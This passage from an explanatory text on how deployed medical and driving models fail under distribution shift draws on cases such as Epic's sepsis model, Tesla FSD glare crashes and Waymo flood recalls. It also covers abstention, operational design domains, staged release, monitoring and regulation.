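Beats from a new patient are not exchangeable with beats from old ones, so the guarantee can fail without the lists growing longer. For the 200 ms beat, the list might contain only "ventricular". Coverage of 90% over many patients could mean that the lists include the right answer for every beat in nine patients and for none in the tenth. The procedure by Han and colleagues avoids this by using labelled beats from the target, which are not available for a new patient.

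Direct checks of the sensor do not involve the model. A monitor can measure the electrical contact between electrode and skin, and a car can count the pixels at maximum brightness or measure the image's contrast. These checks need no labels from the target, but the designer must anticipate the problem and assume that a good signal leads to a good answer. A sharp image of an overturned lorry would pass every check even if the model misread it.

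Strict checks have a drawback. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes a Google system that examined retinal photographs in Thai clinics. The system rejected 393 of the first 1,838 images (21%) as too poor to grade, partly because some rooms were too bright. Rejecting an image was safer than guessing, but it could mean sending a patient to a specialist elsewhere, even when a nurse could see nothing wrong in the picture.

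### How many cases to hand over

A model can act on a warning by abstaining, which means that it declines to answer and a person takes over. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 heartbeats and gets 100 wrong. It hands beats over to a cardiologist, starting with its least confident answers, and the cardiologist labels each of them correctly.

| Beats handed over | Errors among the latest 100 | Errors left | Error rate on the rest |
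|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 100 | 10.0% |
| 100 | 30 | 70 | 7.8% |
| 200 | 20 | 50 | 6.3% |
| 300 | 14 | 36 | 5.1% |
| 400 | 10 | 26 | 4.3% |

Handing 200 beats to the cardiologist halves the number of errors. Halving the error rate on the remaining beats takes 320, because those handed over include many that the model had classified correctly. A perfect warning, which picked out only wrong answers, would achieve this with 53 beats. Picking beats at random would not lower the error rate on the rest.

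A day-long recording contains about 109,000 beats, so handing over 32% means reviewing about 35,000. On real patients, Kim's classifier labelled 23% of normal beats as fusion before adaptation, so a hospital that sent every fusion label to a person would be sending about 13 normal beats a minute. After adaptation, it would send two or three a minute.

Distribution shift can make a model's confidence a worse guide to which answers are wrong, as well as raise the error rate. If a model misclassified 100 of 1,000 heartbeats, with the highest confidence on 60 of them, handing the other 40 to a cardiologist would leave 60 errors in 960 beats, or 6.3%. The cardiologist would have to review many confident answers to bring the rate below 5%. A developer who set the confidence threshold on earlier patients would not detect this from the number of beats handed over.

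There is less time to act on a warning in traffic than in a clinic. A warning one second before a crash gives the driver little chance to respond. A driverless car has no driver to take over, so it must slow down, stop safely or ask for remote help.

### Teslas in glare, fog and dust

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, is investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) warns drivers too late when its cameras cannot see well. FSD steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver supervises, and it relies on cameras alone. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021 and developed software to detect when the cameras' view had degraded. NHTSA alleges that this software fails to detect some bad conditions and does not warn the driver properly, but it has not yet established that there is a defect.

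On 28 November 2023, a Tesla Model Y using FSD struck and killed Johna Story, aged 71, on an Arizona highway. She had got out of her own car to help direct traffic around cars that had already crashed in blinding sun (Transport Topics, *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona*). The earlier crashes show that the same glare can cause human drivers to crash too.

NHTSA opened its investigation in October 2024. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, including the one that killed Story. By March 2026 the count had reached nine crashes, with one person dead and one injured. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact.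 Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla began work on an update to the warning software on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the Arizona crash to the regulator. Its own analysis found that the update, if installed, "may have affected" three of the nine crashes. This is weaker than saying it would have prevented them, and it implies that the update would probably have made no difference to the other six. NHTSA extended its concern to the updated software, although it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

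The count of nine may be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling prevented it from consistently identifying crashes with FSD engaged, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting. Tesla also took seven months to report the Arizona crash. NHTSA announced a separate audit in *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) because it had found numerous Tesla reports submitted several months or more after the crashes.

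Nobody outside Tesla can calculate a crash rate from the nine crashes. A Tesla representative said in April 2026 that customers would soon have driven 10 billion miles with FSD, MarketBeat reported, but the calculation requires the number of miles driven in glare, fog and dust. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model but not by visibility, so even a complete answer would leave the crash rate in bad visibility unknown.

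On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million vehicles, with six more incidents to examine. This is the last stage before the regulator either closes a case or presses for a recall. A letter with 24 requests followed on 2 July. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) covers many of the issues that decide whether a warning works:

- which visibility conditions the system cannot recognise
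- how long it takes from the first sign of poor visibility to an alert, and from the alert to handing over control
- how many examples of fog, glare and dust the warning software's training and test data contained
- how many true and false detections it made, and what Tesla gave up to reduce false braking
- why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime

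The fourth request concerns the trade-off between missed hazards and false alarms. If Tesla made the software less sensitive to prevent unnecessary braking, that choice may have caused some late warnings. The letter also says that drivers in the nine crashes may not have realised that conditions had exceeded FSD's abilities, or that they were responsible for stepping in. On this point, NHTSA asked Tesla about 15 public statements, including one that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions".

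Another request concerns an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", whose contents are not public. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) infers from the document's title that it shows radar detecting what cameras miss, which is plausible but a guess. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had told Electrek's editor that adding high-resolution radar would be better than using cameras alone. He argued that no such radar existed when Tesla chose to rely on cameras, and that ordinary radar added more noise than information.

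Tesla has said little in public about the alleged defect. In April 2025 it announced a way of counting light directly from the camera sensor, which it said removed the effect of glare. A year later its executives said they had changed the cameras on older vehicles and were working with NHTSA. Tesla also settled a lawsuit by Story's daughter on undisclosed terms. Its answers to the July letter were originally due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, including those about the radar document, the individual crashes and false braking. No recall, closure or published answer appears to have followed by early December.

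The investigation covers Tesla's whole camera-based system, along with its alerts and the drivers' responses, so it cannot show whether a segmentation model mislabelled the road in any of these crashes. But it suggests that a warning system can fail to detect the conditions it should warn about, perhaps because the warnings depend on the same cameras as the driving system.

### A driverless car in smoke

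Zoox, Amazon's driverless taxi company, recalled its software after a single incident. On 20 June 2026 one of its cars, with nobody inside, came upon heavy smoke in Las Vegas. The smoke hid a fire scene that firefighters had not closed off with cones. The car drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote employee guided it as it reversed, and emergency workers then put out cones.

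Nobody was hurt in the event. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox stated that the software might not detect and respond to heavy smoke, and estimated that all 105 vehicles running it had the defect. As with the flooded roads that led to a Waymo recall, any car in the fleet could have failed in the same way on the same street. The shared software also made the repair quick, and Zoox had updated every car on public roads by 15 July, 25 days after the event.

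Zoox's cars carry lidar and radar as well as cameras, so extra sensors alone did not prevent the failure. Zoox said it had experienced no other event of this kind, but other companies' cars have had related problems. The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke* reports that the recall came just after NHTSA's administrator demanded that developers stop their vehicles from interfering with emergency crews, and that he described "a clear pattern" that included failures to recognise smoke and flares. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) adds that the regulator had significant safety concerns about this behaviour.

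### Alarms in hospitals

Hospital monitors often fail by raising too many alarms. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) recorded every alarm in five intensive care units for 31 days. Monitors at the 77 beds produced more than 2.5 million alarms, and each bed averaged 187 audible alarms a day. Experts checked 12,671 arrhythmia alarms and found 88.8% were false.

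Wide beats from bundle branch blocks and pacemakers were among the causes of the false alarms. The monitors used conventional software, not modern neural networks, but they had the problem described earlier, that one patient's normal beat can look like another's ventricular beat. For a patient with wide beats, the false alarms continue until the conduction fault or the settings change, so nurses may respond slowly when a real ventricular rhythm begins.

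A well-known failure of a clinical prediction model at a new hospital involves sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The health software company Epic built a model to predict sepsis from patient records, using data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

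Epic's sepsis model raised an alert in 18% of hospital stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the alerts were correct, so doctors would have needed to examine about eight patients to find one case. The AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. Part of this gap may come from a different definition of sepsis, and Epic objected that hospitals need to tune the model before use. But the result shows that a model can both miss many patients and raise many false alarms. Changing the alert threshold would have reduced one problem and worsened the other.

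The arrival of COVID-19 changed the patients in many hospitals at once. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the three weeks before each hospital's first case with the three weeks after. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Some of these alerts may have been useful, since COVID-19 patients were often very ill. Even so, staff at the University of Michigan noticed, without any warning from the software, that there were too many, and the university switched its alerts off in April 2020.

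In October 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled its sepsis model. The company changed its definition of when sepsis begins, made the model less dependent on doctors' orders for antibiotics, and recommended that each hospital train it on its own patients before using it.

A later study shows why those orders matter. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested Epic's model at Michigan again. Its AUC was 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53, barely better than guessing, when they counted only those made before a doctor ordered a blood culture. Much of the model's apparent skill probably came from signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. Training on local patients can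 correct for differences between hospitals, but an alarm that depends on those signs will still come too late to alert the doctor.

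## Limits on use, monitoring and regulation

The University of Michigan switched off its sepsis alerts because they were unreliable. A developer can also limit use before any failure, by allowing a model to run only in conditions like those in which it was tested. This does not require target data from other conditions, which cannot always be collected in advance. For example, if a car stays in the depot whenever snow is forecast, nobody needs to know how it would drive in a blizzard.

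### Operational design domains and intended use

The operational design domain (ODD) of an automated driving system is the set of conditions it is designed for, such as certain roads, weather, light and speeds. The medical counterpart is the intended-use statement, which gives a device's purpose and, together with its indications for use, the patients it is for. The FDA authorised the Apple Watch's ECG app in 2018 to distinguish atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heart rhythm, from a normal rhythm. The app is not intended for people under 22, and under its indications for use it is not recommended for people with other known arrhythmias.

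Limits on a model's use work only if someone can check them without relying on the model. A taxi company can consult a map, a clock and a forecast. A nurse can check a patient's age, or look for a bundle branch block on an old ECG. But no one can check in advance whether a patient's first ventricular beat will resemble the ones in the training data.

A limit also relies on the assumption that everything inside it, such as light snow in different cities, is one domain.

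A driverless taxi company can enforce limits on use by programming its cars to refuse trips outside their operational design domain (ODD). A medical device's intended-use statement mainly restricts what the manufacturer may sell the device for, and American doctors may generally use it on other patients if they judge it appropriate.

### Patients who fall outside the limits

A car can stay parked in a storm, but a patient outside the group a model was tested on still needs a diagnosis. If the model is not used, that patient must rely on whatever other care is available, which may be worse.

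Suppose doctors working alone miss 20% of dangerous arrhythmias, and doctors using a classifier miss 10% in the group it was tested on. In an untested group, there is an 80% chance that the classifier works equally well and a 20% chance that it misleads doctors into missing 50%. The expected share of missed arrhythmias with the classifier is

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50% = 18%,

so excluding the group would do slightly more harm than good. If the chance of a bad result were 30% instead of 20%, the figure would be 22%, and exclusion would be the better choice. Without data from the group, a hospital has to assume one number or the other.

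If a hospital never uses a classifier on rural patients or children because no one has tested it on them, it collects no evidence of how well the classifier works for them, and they can remain excluded as a result. The hospital can avoid this by testing the classifier on these patients' recordings without letting the results affect their care.

### The flooded road in San Antonio

On the night of 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi came to a flooded stretch of 40 mph road in San Antonio. According to Waymo's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that was potentially too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026) reports that the flood then washed the car into Salado Creek, which the filing does not mention. Nobody was hurt.

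Waymo restricted its service the same day. It used weather-related controls and map changes to narrow its "approved scope of operation", excluding more of the conditions in which a car was likely to encounter a flooded, higher-speed road. Four days later, its safety board decided on a recall of all 3,791 of its driving systems capable of driverless operation. Waymo owned every vehicle, so no customer had to bring one in.

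According to Waymo, the defect was that a car on higher-speed roads might slow but not stop after detecting floodwater. More training images of floods might therefore not have prevented the accident, since the car had detected the danger but responded badly. A warning that conditions have left the operational design domain (ODD) is of little use unless the system then responds safely.

Perception may still have been part of the problem. The car detected *potentially* impassable water, and a camera can't easily judge depth from the surface. A car that stopped whenever water might be too deep would be a hazard on a fast road. Waymo left the cause field in the filing blank, so the public can't tell whether the software misjudged the depth or judged it correctly and gave too little weight to the risk.

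High water had also caught another Waymo car in San Antonio about two weeks earlier, according to Government Technology's *Waymo San Antonio Service Pause May Be Its Longest to Date*. By 20 April the company therefore had at least one example from the target domain, though it may not have had time to act on it.

NHTSA replied on 11 May that Waymo had not described a final remedy, and required an amended report (*ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway*, 2026). Waymo must also submit eight quarterly progress reports, then three annual ones.

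### More floods after the recall

The interim restrictions failed within a month. Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that an empty Waymo drove onto a flooded road during storms on 20 May, and that the company halted service in five cities. A passenger in Atlanta said her taxi got stuck in a flooded church car park when it tried to pull over for safety.

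Waymo told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that the streets had flooded before the National Weather Service sent an advisory. It added that such alerts were only one input to its weather monitoring, but the other inputs evidently did not give enough warning either. The company did not answer a question about how a car would respond to a flood from a burst water main. Weather-based restrictions apply only in the conditions that usually cause floods, so they give no protection from a flood on a dry day.

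By 25 May the suspension covered six cities, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026). Waymo was still working on its flood software then and does not appear to have published a final remedy since.

Waymo said it had tracked the San Francisco storm of 18 November in advance and reduced its fleet before suspending service, according to the incident register The Machine Record (*Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, 2026). One car on Oak Street, where several Waymos stalled, stopped in front of water spouting from manholes. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the car blocked one of the few passable lanes. Another taxi's passenger said it pulled over about ten times in an hour and a half.

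The car on Oak Street stopped, as the car in San Antonio should have done, but other drivers then had to veer into deeper water to get past it, the San Francisco Chronicle reported in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026). The incident shows that a car can avoid a flood safely only if it stays off the road beforehand or has somewhere safe to stop. It doesn't show whether Waymo has fixed the defect, which concerned faster roads.

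A power cut in December 2025 had caused the same problem on a larger scale. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled traffic lights. According to the Chronicle, 1,600 Waymos stalled because they needed a person to confirm that they could cross the unlit junctions, and hundreds of requests overwhelmed the staff.

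Waymo's experience on freeways shows how hard it is to know when to lift a restriction. In May it stopped driving on them because its cars handled construction zones badly. It then improved the software's recognition of these zones and began returning to freeways on 25 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). ABC News reported that California temporarily barred Waymo from freeways in November after several incidents, including one in which three cars entered an active construction zone. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo then recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because they could enter closed freeway lanes and might not stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo's tests before its June return had evidently not covered enough kinds of closure.

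### Releasing a model in stages

Limits on use can also help a developer collect the missing data. The developer starts with a small or closely supervised release, records how the model performs, and relaxes the limits as evidence accumulates.

In a hospital, the first stage can be a silent trial, in which the model processes data from new patients as they arrive but doctors do not see its predictions. Researchers later compare the predictions with the patients' diagnoses. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, tested a model that predicts whether an infant's swollen kidney has an obstruction. Its AUC was 0.90 in development but fell to 0.50 in the silent trial, which is no better than guessing.

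The researchers found differences in the infants' ages, which kidney was obstructed, and the image format. After they corrected for these differences, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent-trial data. No infant's treatment had depended on the bad predictions. The trial revealed a failure that a test on the development data had missed, in patients who could not have been in those data.

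A silent trial measures a model's accuracy, but it can't show whether doctors will ignore correct alerts or trust wrong ones. Once doctors start to act on the alerts, accuracy becomes harder to measure. If a sepsis alert leads to early treatment that prevents sepsis, the correct alert looks like a false alarm.

Carmakers can run software in the background while a person drives, and compare what it would have done with what the driver did. This can reveal that the software missed a flood, but not what would have happened if the car had followed the software instead of the driver. To learn that, carmakers have to let the software control the car, usually with a person ready to take over. In July 2026 Waymo was driving Hyundai Ioniq 5 cars with a specialist on board to validate its system on them before using them without a driver.

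Waymo has also approached winter in stages. Its *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes driving tens of thousands of miles in snow in upstate New York, northern Michigan and the Sierra Nevada, but does not state whether a person supervised the cars. The company also tests cars on closed courses, where they can lose grip on ice without endangering anyone, and simulates rare events such as heavy snow in New Orleans. It then opens a service with rules about the local conditions in which cars may run.

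The system can learn a lot about snow from those miles, but they are far fewer than the roughly 800,000 miles without an injury crash needed to show parity with human drivers.

### Who takes the risk

The argument for staged release is that some target data can only be collected through use. Kwong and colleagues recommend a silent trial before clinical use for a similar reason. A developer who waits for complete data will never release the system, and people may meanwhile go without something safer than the alternative.

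The objection is that the developer gains the data while patients and road users bear much of the risk. Patients can usually refuse to join a clinical trial, but a driver who has to steer around a stalled robotaxi never agreed to take part. Entrepreneur's *Waymo Shut Down San Francisco Robotaxis on Christmas* reports that Jeffrey Tumlin, the former head of San Francisco's transport agency, argued that regulators should ask how many driverless cars are reasonable for a given time, area and weather. That would make fleet size part of the limit on use, although an operational design domain (ODD) usually leaves it out.

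A smaller fleet reduces the number of cars that fail at once and the number that fail between the discovery of a problem and its repair. One storm can strand more cars from a larger fleet, perhaps on the same few streets. But a smaller fleet won't necessarily have fewer failures before the company discovers the problem. If every car has the same chance of failing at each flooded road, the expected number of encounters before the first failure is the same for a fleet of any size. A smaller fleet takes longer to reach that number.

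The objection is weakest for silent trials, which expose patients to little risk beyond the use of their data. It is stronger for supervised driving, because the supervisor may react too late, and strongest for driverless cars in conditions where they have driven few miles.

### Checking performance after release

A hospital can keep testing a classifier after release by having a cardiologist label recordings from a random sample of patients. Suppose the classifier fails badly on 5% of patients, and a change in the patients or equipment raises this to 15%. Each month the hospital checks 50 patients and investigates if it finds six or more such failures.

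At the original failure rate, the chance of reaching six failures in any month is 3.8%, or about one false alarm every two years. At the higher rate, the chance is 78%, so the hospital would probably discover the change in the first month. But if the hospital monitors 1,000 patients a month, about 100 more than usual would already have received bad results.

Small groups are harder to protect. If patients with a particular conduction fault make up 2% of the total, the monthly sample contains one of them on average. The classifier could fail on every such patient without setting off the alarm. The hospital can sample more patients from groups it is worried about, but it has to identify those groups first.

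Incident reports are cheaper, but they depend on someone noticing the failure. American manufacturers generally have to tell the FDA within 30 days of learning that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. If a monitor labels ventricular beats as normal and the patient later dies, the doctors may attribute the death to heart disease without suspecting the monitor.

### What regulators ask of medical models

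The FDA reviews a device for its intended use and expects test data to represent the patients the device is intended for. Its draft guidance of January 2025 on AI devices recommends reporting results for relevant subgroups and planning how to monitor performance after release. These recommendations apply to the stated patient population and don't include showing how a heartbeat classifier performs on patients unlike any in its tests.

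A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer obtain approval for future changes in advance. Congress provided for these plans in 2022, and the FDA published final guidance for AI devices in December 2024. A plan has three parts:

- a description of each planned change, such as retraining on recordings from a new type of electrode
- a protocol for making and testing the change, including the results the new version must achieve
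- an assessment of its benefits and risks

The manufacturer can then release the new version without another submission if it followed the plan. This shortens the time between collecting target data and using them, which helps when the data could not exist before release. But the plan is optional and covers only changes the manufacturer foresaw, and the device must stay within its intended use.

In September 2025 the FDA requested public comment on how manufacturers and hospitals should measure AI devices' performance in real use and detect any decline. The request imposes no duties, but it comes closest to the problem of unseen patients because it concerns errors that tests before release did not reveal.

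The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets binding rules for high-risk systems, which include many medical models. Article 10 requires training and test data to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. The data must also reflect the geographical and behavioural setting where the system will be used, as far as that purpose requires. A classifier for Finnish clinics would need data suited to Finnish patients, but the developer only has to cover the setting it has named.

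Article 72 adds a duty to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life. This monitoring can reveal failures on patients whom the original data did not represent, but only after the model has been used on them. Like the FDA, the EU allows for changes that the developer has planned and had assessed in advance.

Under the Act as passed, these duties would apply to AI in medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028 at the latest. A month later it proposed moving medical devices to the part of the Act where most requirements do not apply directly, so the devices would be regulated mainly by medical device law.

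### What regulators ask of automated cars

The AI Act's data and monitoring duties apply to cars only through the EU's vehicle rules. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards. They do not need NHTSA's approval before releasing a driving system, though the agency can investigate defects and press for recalls afterwards. States can impose their own limits, as California did on freeways. Neither the flood recall nor the Tesla investigation required any company to produce evidence in advance about conditions it had not tested.

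Many countries in Europe and Asia apply UN Regulation No. 157, which has been in force since 2021 and covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorway-type roads. The manufacturer must declare the conditions in which the system works. The system must detect when it is leaving those conditions and prompt the driver to take over, and if the driver does not respond, it must stop the car. The tests mainly cover the declared conditions, but showing that the system can detect their limits also requires some evidence about conditions just outside them.

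In January 2026 a UN working party agreed a draft regulation for automated driving systems in general and sent it forward for a vote that June. The draft calls for a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough. It also calls for an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, tests on tracks and roads, and reports on performance in use. The safety case still concerns a declared operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system is designed to operate, but the reports can reveal conditions that the manufacturer overlooked.

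ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, addresses unseen conditions most directly. It covers hazards that arise without any malfunction because the design was inadequate for the situation. The San Antonio flood seems to be such a case. The standard classifies situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers who follow it must reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazardous situations to an acceptable level. Compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

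A developer can't test a situation it doesn't know about, but it can estimate how often new ones occur. Suppose engineers sort 10,000 randomly chosen drives by their most unusual feature, and 30 of the categories contain only one drive. A standard estimate, named after the statisticians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, puts the probability that the next drive belongs to a category not yet recorded at about

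30 / 10,000 = 0.3%.

At this rate, 4,488 cars each making 20 trips a day would encounter new situations on about 270 drives on the first day. The estimate assumes that future drives resemble the sampled ones, so it would be too low in a city with a different climate. It also covers only how often new situations occur, and most of the 270 drives might be harmless. The engineers would have to examine the drives afterward to learn how many were dangerous.
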